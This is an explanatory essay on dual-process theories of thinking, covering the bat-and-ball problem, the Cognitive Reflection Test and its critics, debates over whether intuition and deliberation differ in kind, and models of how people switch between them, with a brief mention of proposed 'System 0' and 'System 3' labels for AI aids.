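# Dual-process theory and its extension to external aids: System 1, System 2, System 0 and System 3

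## The idea of two kinds of thinking

Dual-process theory is a family of accounts in psychology that say people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. The two are best known as System 1 and System 2, names popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The most common example is an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

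Almost everyone thinks first of 10 cents, and many people give that as their answer. Kahneman and the decision researcher Shane Frederick, who first wrote about the problem in 2002, argued that 10 cents comes to mind because $1.10 "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents" and 10 cents seems about right for a ball (quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, 2018).

But a 10-cent ball would need a $1.10 bat to go with it, and the pair would then cost $1.20. One equation gives the correct price. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, and so:

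x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Ten cents would be the right answer to an easier question, in which the bat costs $1.00 rather than $1.00 more than the ball.

Psychologists use the problem to introduce most of their vocabulary. The 10 cents is an intuition, an answer that comes to mind with little effort. Setting up the equation is deliberation, which people do on purpose and in steps. Deliberation depends on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate what they are thinking about. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a usable answer with little effort. Kahneman and Frederick argued that many heuristics work by attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they face, usually without noticing. A "cognitive miser" is a person who puts no more thought into a task than it seems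 to need. In his book, Kahneman concluded from the bat-and-ball problem that many people trust their intuitions too much and find mental effort mildly unpleasant.

Later work has complicated the example. In 2023 Frederick and Andrew Meyer published 59 further studies, most of them on this one problem, with more than 72,000 participants. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that one experiment suggested most people reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. People can often describe how they reached their answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that System 1 works outside awareness. Nearly half of the online participants still answered 10 cents after the experimenters told them it was wrong.

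### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined the bat-and-ball problem with two similar ones to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Each problem has a lure, a tempting wrong answer.

| Problem | Lure | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat is a dollar more expensive. What is the price of the ball? | 10 cents | 5 cents | The two prices must differ by a full dollar |
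| Five machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes | Each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes |
| A patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and covers a lake on day 48. When did it cover half? | 24 days | 47 days | The last doubling takes it from half to whole |

The mathematics is easy once someone explains it. The test is meant to measure "cognitive reflection", which Frederick defined as the ability or disposition to resist reporting the first response that comes to mind.

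His evidence that the lures come to mind first was partly informal. The lures made up most of the wrong answers. In the margins of the test papers he found 10 cents crossed out beside 5 cents, but never the reverse. People who gave the lure as their answer also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who answered correctly guessed 62%. He added that people do much better when no answer comes to mind immediately, as when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* (Sinayev and Peters, 2015) cites a later study that casts doubt on this last point, in which 58% of people still got problems of the banana-and-bagel kind wrong.

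Across 3,428 respondents, mostly American students, the average score was 1.24 out of 3. A third solved none of the items and 17% solved all three. The test became popular because these three items predicted so much. Offered $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, 60% of the top scorers chose to wait, but only 35% of those who scored zero did. Top scorers were also twice as likely to pass up a sure $100 for a 75% chance of $200.

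Frederick compared the CRT with an older measure of need for cognition, a personality trait defined as the tendency to engage in and enjoy thinking. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with statements such as that abstract thinking appeals to them. Among the 944 people who completed both measures, the correlation was 0.22, about half the CRT's correlation with the SAT, a college entrance test (0.44). People who enjoy thinking can therefore still fail to notice the lure. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, saw an advantage in the CRT because it measures what people do rather than what they report about themselves.

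The main objection to the CRT is that it may simply be a short mathematics test, as its correlation with the SAT suggests. To answer "5 cents", a person has to reject the lure and then set up and solve the equation, and can fail at either step. Sinayev and Peters therefore scored the steps separately. They measured reflection by the share of answers that avoided the lure, and calculation by the share of those answers that were correct. In two studies, the first with 1,413 participants, calculation predicted better decisions, including more patient choices and healthier personal finances, while reflection added nothing to the prediction.

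Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, tested whether resisting a lure takes a separate ability. They gave 252 online workers 24 problems: six of the CRT type, six ordinary mathematics problems that also had a quick and tempting wrong answer, and twelve that had none. If the ability is separate, a statistical model with two abilities should describe the results better than a model with one. The two-ability model did no better, and a second study with different people and different problems gave the same result. How well a problem predicted people's reasoning and choices depended on its quality as a mathematics problem, whether or not it had a lure. Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić, in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, likewise found the numerical CRT practically indistinguishable from numerical ability. A verbal version overlapped less with mathematics, but it no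 longer predicted open-minded thinking after they controlled for intelligence and numerical skill.

The two camps then ran a study together, *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024). The group, which included Bar-Hillel, Frederick and Kahneman, gave 4,407 people an eight-item CRT and eight mathematics problems of similar difficulty but without strongly tempting wrong answers. The CRT predicted numeracy less well than the mathematics problems did, but it was better at predicting everything else they measured: beliefs about religion and the paranormal, choices involving delay and risk, and answers to trick questions that required little or no mathematics.

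They also told participants which answers were wrong and let them try again. They reasoned that someone who knows of the error no longer has to spot the lure unaided, leaving mostly mathematics. Average scores rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. The corrected scores correlated more strongly with numeracy and less strongly with risk preferences and the non-mathematical trick questions, as expected if the first attempt had measured reflection. The correlation with beliefs did not change overall.

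This is the best evidence so far that the CRT measures something besides arithmetic, and it is more convincing because two of its authors had argued the opposite. But it does not show that the test measures only reflection. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.75, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest claims depend on a statistical correction for measurement error. Any one person's low score may still come from weak mathematics. The time people take is also a poor guide, since *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* cites a correlation of only 0.18 between how long they spend on CRT problems and whether they get them right.

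Another difficulty is that the test's problems have become well known. People who have seen them before score higher, although researchers disagree about whether this makes the test less predictive. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) picked four less familiar items from trick questions found online and gave them to 473 adults, who also described what they would do in situations such as a health influencer contradicting their doctor. Higher scorers were more likely to plan to check official sources, but their decisions did not differ from those of lower scorers.

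### Where the distinction came from

No one person invented the idea. Evans, in *Dual Process Theories*, finds it in ancient Greek philosophy and in Freud, and notes that several twentieth-century authors arrived at it independently in separate fields. Psychologists usually trace it to William James, who in the late nineteenth century distinguished associative thought, which only reproduces past experience, from "true reasoning", which can deal with new situations. Raekstad (2016), in *The philosophical pre-history of the duplex mind*, argues that David Hume had a full theory of this kind more than 150 years earlier. Güss and Powell (2026), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, begin with Kant in 1781. Kant fits less well because he was classifying kinds of knowledge and said little about fast and slow thinking.

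The modern theory of reasoning grew out of a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over A and 7, because only an A without a 3 could break it. Most people choose A and 3, or A alone. In 1975 Wason and Jonathan Evans argued that people were simply picking the cards named in the rule. Yet the participants never gave this reason, and said they were trying to prove the rule true or false. Wason and Evans concluded that one process had produced the choice and another had made up a justification afterwards, which suggested that conscious reasoning may come after the decision it is supposed to explain. They called these Type 1 and Type 2 processes.

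In 1996, Steven Sloman distinguished the two kinds of thinking by how they work. One uses associations and the other uses rules, and they operate side by side, so a person can feel the pull of an intuition while knowing an argument against it. In 1999, Keith Stanovich grouped the field's various pairs of terms under the neutral labels System 1 and System 2, which he and Richard West developed further in a 2000 article. Stanovich also considered how people differ. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, describes Stanovich and West's finding that people who solved the abstract card puzzle had much higher SAT scores than those who did not. Ability mattered far less for versions about everyday rules, such as a minimum age for drinking beer, which suggests that System 1 can solve those alone.

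Kahneman connected these ideas with his long-running research on errors of judgment. In his 2002 chapter with Frederick, System 1 proposes an answer and System 2 either endorses it, often casually, or corrects it. His 2003 article presented the two systems as general modes of thought, and his 2011 book made them widely known.

### The usual list of features

By then each system had collected a long list of properties. Evans drew the lists together from across the literature, and a shortened version looks like this:

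| System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|
| Fast | Slow |
| Automatic | Controlled |
| Low effort | High effort |
| Unconscious | Conscious |
| High capacity, parallel | Low capacity, one step at a time |
| Associative | Rule-based |
| Tied to context | Abstract |
| Old in evolution, shared with animals | Recent, distinctively human |
| Independent of working memory | Limited by working memory |
| Independent of general intelligence | Linked to general intelligence |

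This division is disputed, and Evans himself warned readers not to infer two systems from the neat columns. He was more concerned about the left-hand column, because it covers many unconscious processes with separate histories. Güss and Powell, by contrast, believe that most of the rival names describe the same two things. They used a language model trained on scientific texts to compare their own paraphrases of the definitions, and found high similarity within each column. But they didn't compare definitions across the columns, so the scores don't show whether the method would have distinguished fast thinking from slow. Still, their warning about new labels for old ideas applies to anyone who proposes a further system.

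All the entries in the table describe processes inside one person's head. Frederick's original example of System 2 thinking, finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places "without a calculator", becomes hard to classify if a calculator is allowed. The person then gets the answer, 138.43, in seconds and using almost no working memory, which fits the left side of the table. But the answer doesn't come from intuition. The calculator produces it by an exact, rule-based method, which fits the right side.

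A person using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. Attali and Bar-Hillel let their participants use one, but a calculator doesn't protect against the lure, since anyone who enters 1.10 − 1.00 will get 0.10. An AI model can solve the whole problem and return "5 cents" to someone who never noticed the lure. Some researchers have responded by adding a "System 0" for AI that filters information before people think and a "System 3" for AI that people consult for answers. One could also argue that two kinds of thinking are enough to describe what happens when a person takes an answer from a device, because the person still judges, quickly or carefully, whether to trust it.

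## What distinguishes System 1 from System 2, and whether the division is real

Whether AI calls for a further system depends on what counts as a system, and psychologists disagree about that even for Systems 1 and 2. One reason is that "two systems" can mean at least three things. It can mean two types of process, so that intuition and deliberation differ in kind and not only in speed or effort. It can mean two systems in the brain, each with its own mechanisms. Or it can mean two styles of thinking, as when people call one colleague careful and another impulsive.

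Checking a restaurant bill can illustrate the differences between styles, types and systems of thinking. A diner can add up the items slowly, quickly or at any speed in between, and these differ only in style because she is adding either way. Seeing at a glance that the total looks too high may be a different type of process from adding. If so, it is still an open question whether the two types belong to separate systems, with one part of the brain producing all such impressions and another doing all the deliberate work.

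Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend only the claim about types. They believe that a real difference in type must come from different brain mechanisms, but not that there are exactly two. For this reason, Stanovich has dropped his own labels, System 1 and System 2. He replaces System 1 with "the autonomous set of systems", which includes some emotional responses, conditioned associations and skills practised until they need no attention. Evans also doubts that System 2 is a single system. In a passage quoted in the online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, he compares Type 2 systems to committees that form to deal with one problem and then disband.

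Evans and Stanovich treat thinking styles, which they call modes, as variation within Type 2 thinking. The need for cognition questionnaire measures a style, and so do comparisons between the "holistic" thinking of East Asians and the "analytic" thinking of Westerners. Styles run along a continuum, so finding a continuum of styles does not show that the two types are one. Critics have sometimes confused styles with types. Newstead, for example, thought it a problem for the theory that superstitious people were no more likely than others to say they trusted their intuitions. Evans and Stanovich reply that superstition is a style, which concerns how people regulate their beliefs, and does not show how much Type 1 processing they do.

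The claim about types also combines two ideas, which Sorensen (2016) separates in *The Unity of Higher Cognition*, a thesis against dual-process theory. The first is that certain features of thinking occur together, and the second is that one mechanism underlies each group of features. Most of the criticism has been about the first idea.

### The alignment objection

Two psychologists, Keren and Schul, made this criticism at length in 2009. David Melnikoff and John Bargh took it up in 2018 and called it the alignment problem. The argument goes roughly as follows:

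1. Dual-process theorists sort thinking into two kinds with a list of paired features, such as unconscious and conscious, or unintended and intended.
2. The list describes two kinds of thinking only if the features in each column tend to occur together.
3. Nobody has shown that they do, and in many familiar cases they do not.
4. So the list does not describe two kinds of thinking.

Six either-or features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the features always went together, all thinking would fall into two of these combinations, one with every System 1 feature and one with every System 2 feature. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) point out in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* that the other 62 would be empty.

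Melnikoff and Bargh focus on four features: whether a process is conscious, intended, controllable and efficient, meaning that it takes little mental effort. One of their examples is a skilled typist, who types quickly and without monitoring each keystroke, which are features of System 1. But she starts typing only when she means to, and intention is a feature of System 2. Similarly, people rarely know which rules of grammar they are using when they speak, yet they generally speak only when they intend to.

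The bat-and-ball problem is harder to divide into two processes than typing, which could be split into a decision to write something and the finger movements that follow. The thought of 10 cents is uncontrollable, in that no experiment has led people to think first of 8 cents or 13 cents instead. But it is also intended, because it comes to mind only when the reader is trying to solve the problem. Melnikoff and Bargh say the same of many of the biases that made dual-process theory popular. For example, people asked whether more English words begin with K or have K as their third letter wrongly choose the first, because such words come to mind more easily. They can hardly avoid this error, but they make it only when they are trying to judge the frequencies.

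Unconscious processes are also not always efficient. People can learn some tasks quickly from a spoken rule, or slowly without being able to state any rule, and here the unconscious route is the inefficient one. Melnikoff and Bargh further argue that each feature is a mixture. For example, someone whose choice reflects a hint they did not notice is conscious of the choice but not of the hint's influence.

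These examples show that a mental process can have some of a system's typical features without the others, but not how often this happens. A list of typical features can be useful despite exceptions, just as it is useful to know that birds typically fly even though penguins do not. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, go further and say there are good reasons to assume that the features are completely uncorrelated. Establishing this would require measuring the features of a fair sample of mental processes, and it is not clear what a fair sample would be. The opposite claim, that the features tend to occur together, requires the same evidence, and dual-process theorists made that claim first without such a survey.

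Some researchers accept the mismatches and keep both systems. In *Beyond the Surface*, Hochman (2024) discusses the recognition heuristic, by which a person who has heard of only one of two options assumes it is the better or larger one. Some theorists have assigned such heuristics to System 2, yet this one relies entirely on familiarity, supposedly a mark of System 1. Hochman concludes that researchers should stop using the amount of information people weigh to decide which system is at work, since either system can use a little or a lot.

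### Defining features and correlates

Evans and Stanovich agree that the features on the long list do not reliably occur together. Evans had already written in 2006 that it was "far from evident" that a coherent theory of two systems was possible. But they think critics have attacked a claim that no dual-process theorist has made, that all the features always occur together. They argue that separating two types requires only a single property that all processes of one type have and all processes of the other lack. The remaining features can be correlates, which often accompany a type but do not define it.

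The defining feature of Type 1 processes is autonomy, meaning that they run whenever their trigger appears, without needing attention or instructions from elsewhere. For example, a fluent reader who sees a word in a familiar language cannot help reading it.

Type 2 processing has two defining features, which Evans and Stanovich developed separately. Evans emphasizes working memory, while Stanovich emphasizes cognitive decoupling, the ability to hold a supposition in mind apart from what one believes. To check the answer of 10 cents, a person supposes that it is right, works out the prices that would follow, and rejects it when the total is wrong. The check works only if the person keeps the imagined prices separate from the real ones. Evans and Stanovich regard their definitions as compatible, because keeping a supposition separate uses working memory, and working memory capacity is closely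 related to the kind of intelligence that predicts success at such tasks. Stanovich and Toplak consider the evidence for decoupling even more convincing than the evidence for autonomy.

Dependence on working memory explains why some of the other features are common. Working memory holds little and handles one step at a time, so processes that depend on it are usually slow and sequential, and people with more of it usually do better. This dependence also explains the exceptions. Deliberation can go wrong when a person applies a bad rule, and intuition can be right when practice has taught it which cues to trust. Evans and Stanovich call an environment "benign" if its cues are useful and well practised and nobody is exploiting people who rely on them. It becomes "hostile" when others learn which cues trigger Type 1 processing and arrange them for their own benefit, as advertisers and supermarket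 designers do.

The definition of Type 1 is hard to apply to processes that start only when a person has a goal. Evans and Stanovich count highly practised skills as Type 1 and say that such processes do not depend on higher-level control. Yet a typist does not type every word she sees, and people do not think of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem unless they are trying to answer it. If the intention is part of the trigger, these processes are autonomous only once a person has set a goal. If it isn't, then the 10-cent answer, the best-known intuition in the field, is not autonomous.

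Their main evidence for two types comes from belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In three experiments published in 1983, Evans and colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. In one example, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Most people accepted this conclusion, which is believable but does not follow. The premises imply instead that some cigarettes are not addictive.

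| Conclusion | Believable? | Does it follow? | People who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Some vitamin tablets are not nutritional | No | Yes | 56% |
| Some addictive things are not cigarettes | Yes | No | 71% |
| Some millionaires are not rich people | No | No | 10% |

Both logic and belief affect people's answers, but Evans and Stanovich admit that this alone shows only that two things influence people. They put more weight on the finding that accuracy falls and belief bias rises when people must answer quickly or remember something else at the same time. If these conditions only made the task harder, people should guess more, and guessing would weaken the effects of both belief and logic.

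Differences between people and brain imaging both suggest that reasoning involves more than one mechanism. More intelligent participants are better at ignoring their beliefs, but in one study they did so only when the experimenters told them to reason logically. Imaging shows that different brain areas are active when people follow the logic than when they follow their beliefs, and that regions of the right prefrontal cortex are active when they override a belief. This doesn't show that there are exactly two mechanisms, since Evans himself notes that different reasoning tasks activate a wide variety of regions. *Spot the difference* (2012) nevertheless predicts that the debate will be settled by whether researchers can find distinct cognitive and neural systems.

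Evans and Stanovich add that people can usually explain how they reached a correct answer, but say they know of no participant who gave belief bias as the reason for a wrong one. This argument is weaker than it seems because many people can describe how they arrived at 10 cents, the common wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

### How much the reply concedes

Several critics responded in the same issue of the journal. In *A tale of two systems*, Keren (2013) objected to using working memory as the dividing line, because processes use it to varying degrees. Nadurak, who reviews the exchange in the philosophy journal *Diametros*, notes that Evans and Stanovich themselves say Type 1 processes make "minimal demands" on working memory, rather than none. If the amount varies continuously, the theory needs a cutoff between Type 1 and Type 2, and Keren argued that it can't be tested without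 one.

Osman (2013), in *A Case Study*, examined the proposed defining features and concluded that the evidence fits differences of degree and differences of kind equally well. Another commentary, *Only One?* (2013), argues that Evans and Stanovich's own model resembles the single-process theory they were arguing against, because in their model intuition supplies a default answer and deliberation may or may not intervene.

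Keren's objection is serious because Evans and Stanovich need at least one feature that is either present or absent. Decoupling does not clearly meet this requirement, although it looks more promising than working memory because a person seems either to keep a supposition apart from their beliefs or not. Stanovich defines it as the ability to sustain that separation, which people can do for longer or shorter times and with more or less success.

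Supporters have not settled on a definition either. The psychologist Valerie Thompson, who works within the theory, welcomed autonomy as a clear and testable mark of Type 1. She considered defining Type 2 as whatever a person controls, but decided against it because Type 2 thinking can also start automatically. Evans later became dissatisfied with his own definition of Type 1, which describes such processes only by what they lack and so includes things like visual perception. He proposed adding a feeling of rightness, the confidence that comes with an intuitive answer.

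Nadurak proposes classifying single steps of thinking instead of whole processes. A doctor may know without reflection that a class of drugs has many side effects, then work out deliberately that a new drug belongs to that class. The reasoning is mixed, but each step is either under conscious control or not. Nadurak accepts that control comes in degrees, but argues that the distinction still holds as long as some steps involve no control, just as animals with weak backbones are still vertebrates. This handles the case of the typist well, but it relies on consciousness, which Evans and Stanovich had avoided because it has no agreed definition.

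Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), including Evans, Stanovich and Thompson, replied to Melnikoff and Bargh in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*. They said that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy, and that whether other features aligned with it was largely irrelevant to current research. Melnikoff and Bargh responded that a feature unconnected with any other predicts nothing, so a theory built on it would not be a theory. They also quoted passages in which members of the group still described Type 1 thinking as fast and Type 2 as slow, as De Neys had done the year before.

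Both sides overstate their case. The 2013 version of the theory does make predictions. If Type 2 thinking needs working memory, then giving people something to remember should interfere with it, and in the belief-bias experiments it did. But researchers can't observe decoupling directly, so they infer it from speed, accuracy or what people report, which works only if these tend to accompany decoupling. The theory therefore needs some alignment between these features and decoupling, though not perfect alignment, and how strong it is must be determined by experiment.

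### One process instead of two

If the difference is one of degree, a single kind of process might explain both intuition and deliberation. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose that all judgments apply rules of the form "if these cues, then this judgment". Unlike most dual-process theorists, they hold that a person can apply the same rule intuitively or deliberately.

Their best example is a rule for catching a ball. A fielder fixes his gaze on a high ball and runs so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, which brings him to where the ball lands. He doesn't need to calculate its path, and dogs do something similar when they catch a Frisbee. Sailors learn the same rule deliberately and use it to avoid collisions. If another boat stays at a constant angle, the two are on course to collide and the sailor should turn.

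Practice can also move a rule from deliberate to intuitive use. A concert pianist follows the rules of music with hardly any of the attention a beginner needs. In experiments, telling golfers to attend to each movement of the swing made experienced players less accurate and novices more accurate.

Anyone who proposes a single kind of process still has to explain why people think so differently at different times. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer attribute the differences to which rule a person selects. The task and the person's memory first narrow the options to a few rules. The person then chooses among them based on how hard each is to apply, how much attention and motivation they have available, and how well they expect each to work in the circumstances. In one study, some pieces of information were much more reliable than others, and the share of judgments consistent with relying on the single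 best piece rose from 28% to 71% as people gained experience. When the pieces were about equally reliable, the share fell to 12%.

This account can also explain the belief-bias results. Judging a conclusion by whether it is believable is an easier rule to apply than checking its logic, so people who are hurried or busy will fall back on the easier rule and make systematic errors rather than random ones. Evans and Stanovich anticipate this reply and reject it because of the other evidence for a difference in kind, but the experiments on time pressure and memory are consistent with both explanations.

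Evans and Stanovich's better answer is that the word "rule" covers too much. Any automatic process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so two quite different mechanisms could both follow rules. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer try to limit the term by saying that a falling apple conforms to a law but does not follow a rule, because it has no mental representation of one, whereas people can learn, forget and replace their rules. But one of their own examples of rule-based intuition is an illusion in which shaded dots look hollow or raised because the brain assumes that light comes from above. They describe that rule as hard-wired, and people cannot simply replace it.

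The examples of the fielder and the sailor show that the content of a rule does not determine how a person applies it. The fielder runs without thinking about angles, while the novice sailor has to keep the instruction in mind and compare it with what he sees. This does not refute dual-process theory either, because Evans and Stanovich could describe the two cases as one rule applied through two types of process.

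In 2021 De Neys concluded that experiments could not settle whether there is one process or two, and that the answer would make little difference to research. Dewey, in *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, agrees only as long as single-process and dual-process theorists argue about defining properties, and recommends that they treat their theories as cognitive models. Researchers can then compare the models' numerical predictions with what people do.

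Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, ran an experiment of this kind. They asked 128 people online to make 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, four experts predicted whether each stock would do well or badly, and the screen showed how often each expert had been right in the past. The experimenters randomly assigned 67 people to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and 61 to take their time and reflect. They recorded each person's choices, decision times and confidence.

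Different ways of deciding can give different answers to the same problem. In one of the 60 choices the most accurate expert, right 94% of the time, recommended both stocks and so was no help. The next, right 79% of the time, preferred stock B, while the other two, right 73% and 63% of the time, preferred stock A. A person who follows the best expert with a preference chooses B. One who counts recommendations chooses A. So does one who weighs each expert by how far they beat a coin toss, because the two who prefer A together outweigh the one who prefers B:

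(0.73 − 0.50) + (0.63 − 0.50) = 0.36

0.79 − 0.50 = 0.29

Forst and Glöckner compared these three step-by-step strategies with a network model that processes all the information at once. In the network, each expert's prediction supports or opposes a stock, and support for a stock also flows back to the experts who favour it. The process repeats until the network settles on one stock. The number of repetitions predicts how long a person will take, and the final gap between the stocks predicts how confident they will be. If deliberation is a different kind of process, people who deliberate should shift towards the step-by-step strategies.

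People told to deliberate took 9.2 seconds per choice on average, against 5.6 seconds for those told to decide intuitively, and described their thinking as more conscious. They also chose the statistically best answer slightly more often (91% against 87%). But the researchers found no significant shift in strategy. The network model best fit 59% of participants overall, the weighing strategy 28% and the two simpler strategies 13%. A second analysis tested the models on choices not used to fit them. The network model did best for 74% of the intuitive group and 66% of the deliberate group, which was also not a significant difference. It predicted decision times and confidence better for people who were deliberating, although the idea of separate processes implies the reverse.

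People decided faster when the experts agreed, even though the number of predictions on the screen never changed. If they had been adding up weights one after another, they should have taken about as long in either case.

This is good evidence that slower, more careful and more conscious thinking can differ from quick thinking only in degree, but weaker evidence that all deliberation does. With 128 participants, the study could have missed a modest shift in strategy, and Forst and Glöckner could compare only the models they had chosen. All the information was on the screen, and participants didn't have to suppose anything false or suppress a strong belief, so the task may have involved little of the decoupling that Evans and Stanovich consider essential. Forst and Glöckner write that other tasks, or other ways of making people deliberate, may involve processes that differ in kind.

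### Dividing System 2, or building it from System 1

Forst and Glöckner interpret their result using Stanovich's model, which divides Type 2 thinking into the algorithmic mind and the reflective mind. The autonomous mind sits below both and produces Type 1 processes. The algorithmic mind can interrupt those processes and keep suppositions separate from beliefs. The reflective mind contains a person's goals and habits of thought, and it determines whether the algorithmic mind interrupts anything. On this interpretation, instructions to take one's time acted on the reflective mind without prompting different operations in the algorithmic mind.

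Stanovich makes the division because psychologists already measure the two parts separately. Intelligence tests measure how well people can reason when they try, while questionnaires on thinking dispositions measure whether they tend to try, for example by looking for other points of view or matching the strength of their opinions to the evidence. A clever person who is not inclined to check may therefore answer 10 cents, and a conscientious person may check but still fail to solve the equation. The division also explains why intelligent participants in the belief-bias study ignored their beliefs only when told to reason logically. They could have done so without the instruction but had not seen the need.

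The model places styles of thinking in the reflective mind, and it allows for continuous variation between people while keeping the types distinct. It also shows how much the number of systems depends on what a theorist counts. Stanovich counts two types of processing but three levels of control, all within one person's mind, and he doesn't regard the levels as separate systems.

The philosopher Keith Frankish revises the theory in *Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction*, proposing that Type 2 processes are things a person does intentionally and Type 1 processes are things that go on inside the person. He compares Type 2 processes to singing and Type 1 processes to pumping blood. Both happen in the body, but only singing is an action of the person and responds to what they believe and want.

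He has since argued that System 2 is a "virtual" system with no machinery of its own in the brain. When people reason, they manipulate symbols such as words, numerals and diagrams, on paper or in the imagination. System 1 produces each of these manipulations, and together they break a hard problem into pieces that System 1 can solve.

Long division is his example. Few people can divide 952 by 7 at a glance, but the written method breaks the problem into questions they can answer from memory. Seven goes into 9 once, leaving 2. Bringing down the 5 makes 25, and seven goes into that three times, leaving 4. Bringing down the 2 makes 42, which is six sevens, so the answer is 136. Each step is nearly automatic, but keeping the steps in order and remembering the intermediate results is slow and takes effort.

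*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* reaches a similar view by applying Evans and Stanovich's definition to Kahneman's examples. To multiply 17 by 24, a person might recall that 10 times 24 is 240, work out that 7 times 24 is 168, and add the two to get 408. Working memory holds the problem and the partial results but could not produce them on its own. Even counting each "a" on a page depends on recognizing the letter automatically, while working memory keeps the count.

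This view explains why deliberation strains attention and working memory, since imagining symbols and keeping track of them requires both. It also explains why people can often report how they reasoned, because they remember the words and images they used. It does not imply that intuition could reach every such answer in one step. So far, though, the view's support comes mainly from examples like these, and brain imaging would have trouble ruling it out, because Frankish too would predict extra brain activity when people reason. He expects deliberation to draw on working memory, language and perception as well as System 1.

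If Frankish is right, the division between the two systems is real but does not separate two parts of the brain. On his account, people deliberate using intuitive abilities and symbols they have learned from others, and they need not do it entirely in their heads. Someone who divides 952 by 7 on paper reasons in the same way as someone who does it mentally, but uses written numerals instead of imagined ones.

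## How people move from intuition to deliberation

Most people don't expect to divide 952 by 7 at a glance, so they start working it out straight away. In the bat-and-ball problem, an answer comes to mind at once, so a person who keeps thinking must have some reason to doubt it. Dual-process theorists disagree about what that reason is. Their models differ in when deliberation starts and what intuition can produce before then.

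### Three kinds of model

The standard account, which Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich all adopted, is the default-interventionist model. Applied to the bat-and-ball problem, it works as follows:

1. A person reads the problem and thinks of 10 cents.
2. The person either accepts this answer, which ends the process, or starts to deliberate.
3. A person who deliberates checks 10 cents, finds that it is wrong and works out the correct answer, 5 cents.

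Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) point out that, if this is right, people who answer 5 cents should be aware of both answers, because they thought of 10 cents first. People who answer 10 cents should be aware only of that answer.

In parallel models, which Sloman and Seymour Epstein proposed in the 1990s, intuition and deliberation start together. The person is already working on the equation when 10 cents comes to mind. Once the calculation gives 5 cents, the two answers conflict and the person has to choose. Deliberation needs no trigger in these models because it is always running.

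In hybrid models, deliberation still starts later, but intuition can supply more than one answer. Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015), in *What makes us think?*, proposed a version with three stages. First, the problem brings several intuitions to mind. The bat-and-ball problem, for example, might prompt a strong intuition of 10 cents and a weaker one of 5 cents. The person may then notice that these answers conflict, and if they don't, they answer 10 cents. Noticing the conflict may lead them to deliberate, either to work out the ball's price or to find reasons for the answer they already prefer.

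Hybrid theorists usually cite practice to explain how 5 cents, the correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem, can come to mind without calculation. An adult answers 3 × 10 instantly, but a child who is learning to multiply has to add 10 + 10 + 10. Years of school mathematics could similarly turn some answers that once took deliberation into intuitions, stronger in some people than in others.

### Exclusivity and the switch problem

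In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) argues that the older models mistakenly assume people can reach certain answers only by deliberating. He calls this assumption exclusivity. It concerns problems in which a tempting answer conflicts with the correct one, as 10 cents does with 5 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. It does not extend to simple sums such as 2 + 2, which adults can do intuitively.

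Exclusivity makes it hard to explain how people switch from intuition to deliberation. Noticing a conflict between two answers is supposed to start deliberation. But if only deliberation can produce 5 cents, a person who has just thought of 10 cents has no other answer to compare it with, and so can't notice the conflict until they are already deliberating.

Theorists have proposed several solutions to this problem, and De Neys rejects each of them. One is that people monitor their intuitions with a light form of deliberation. But if light deliberation can find 5 cents, the answer never needed much effort, and if it can't, it won't detect the conflict either. Another is to add a separate monitor that compares the outputs of the two systems. Some theorists called this monitor "System 3", which is unrelated to the later use of the name for AI. This monitor would also need the deliberate answer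 before it could make the comparison.

Parallel models avoid the problem, but they imply that people spend effort on every question, including the many that intuition gets right, and that they have to wait for the slow answer before they can trust the fast one. A last option is that people never start deliberating by themselves once they have an intuition. De Neys considers this coherent, but it can't explain why some people reach the correct answer of 5 cents without prompting.

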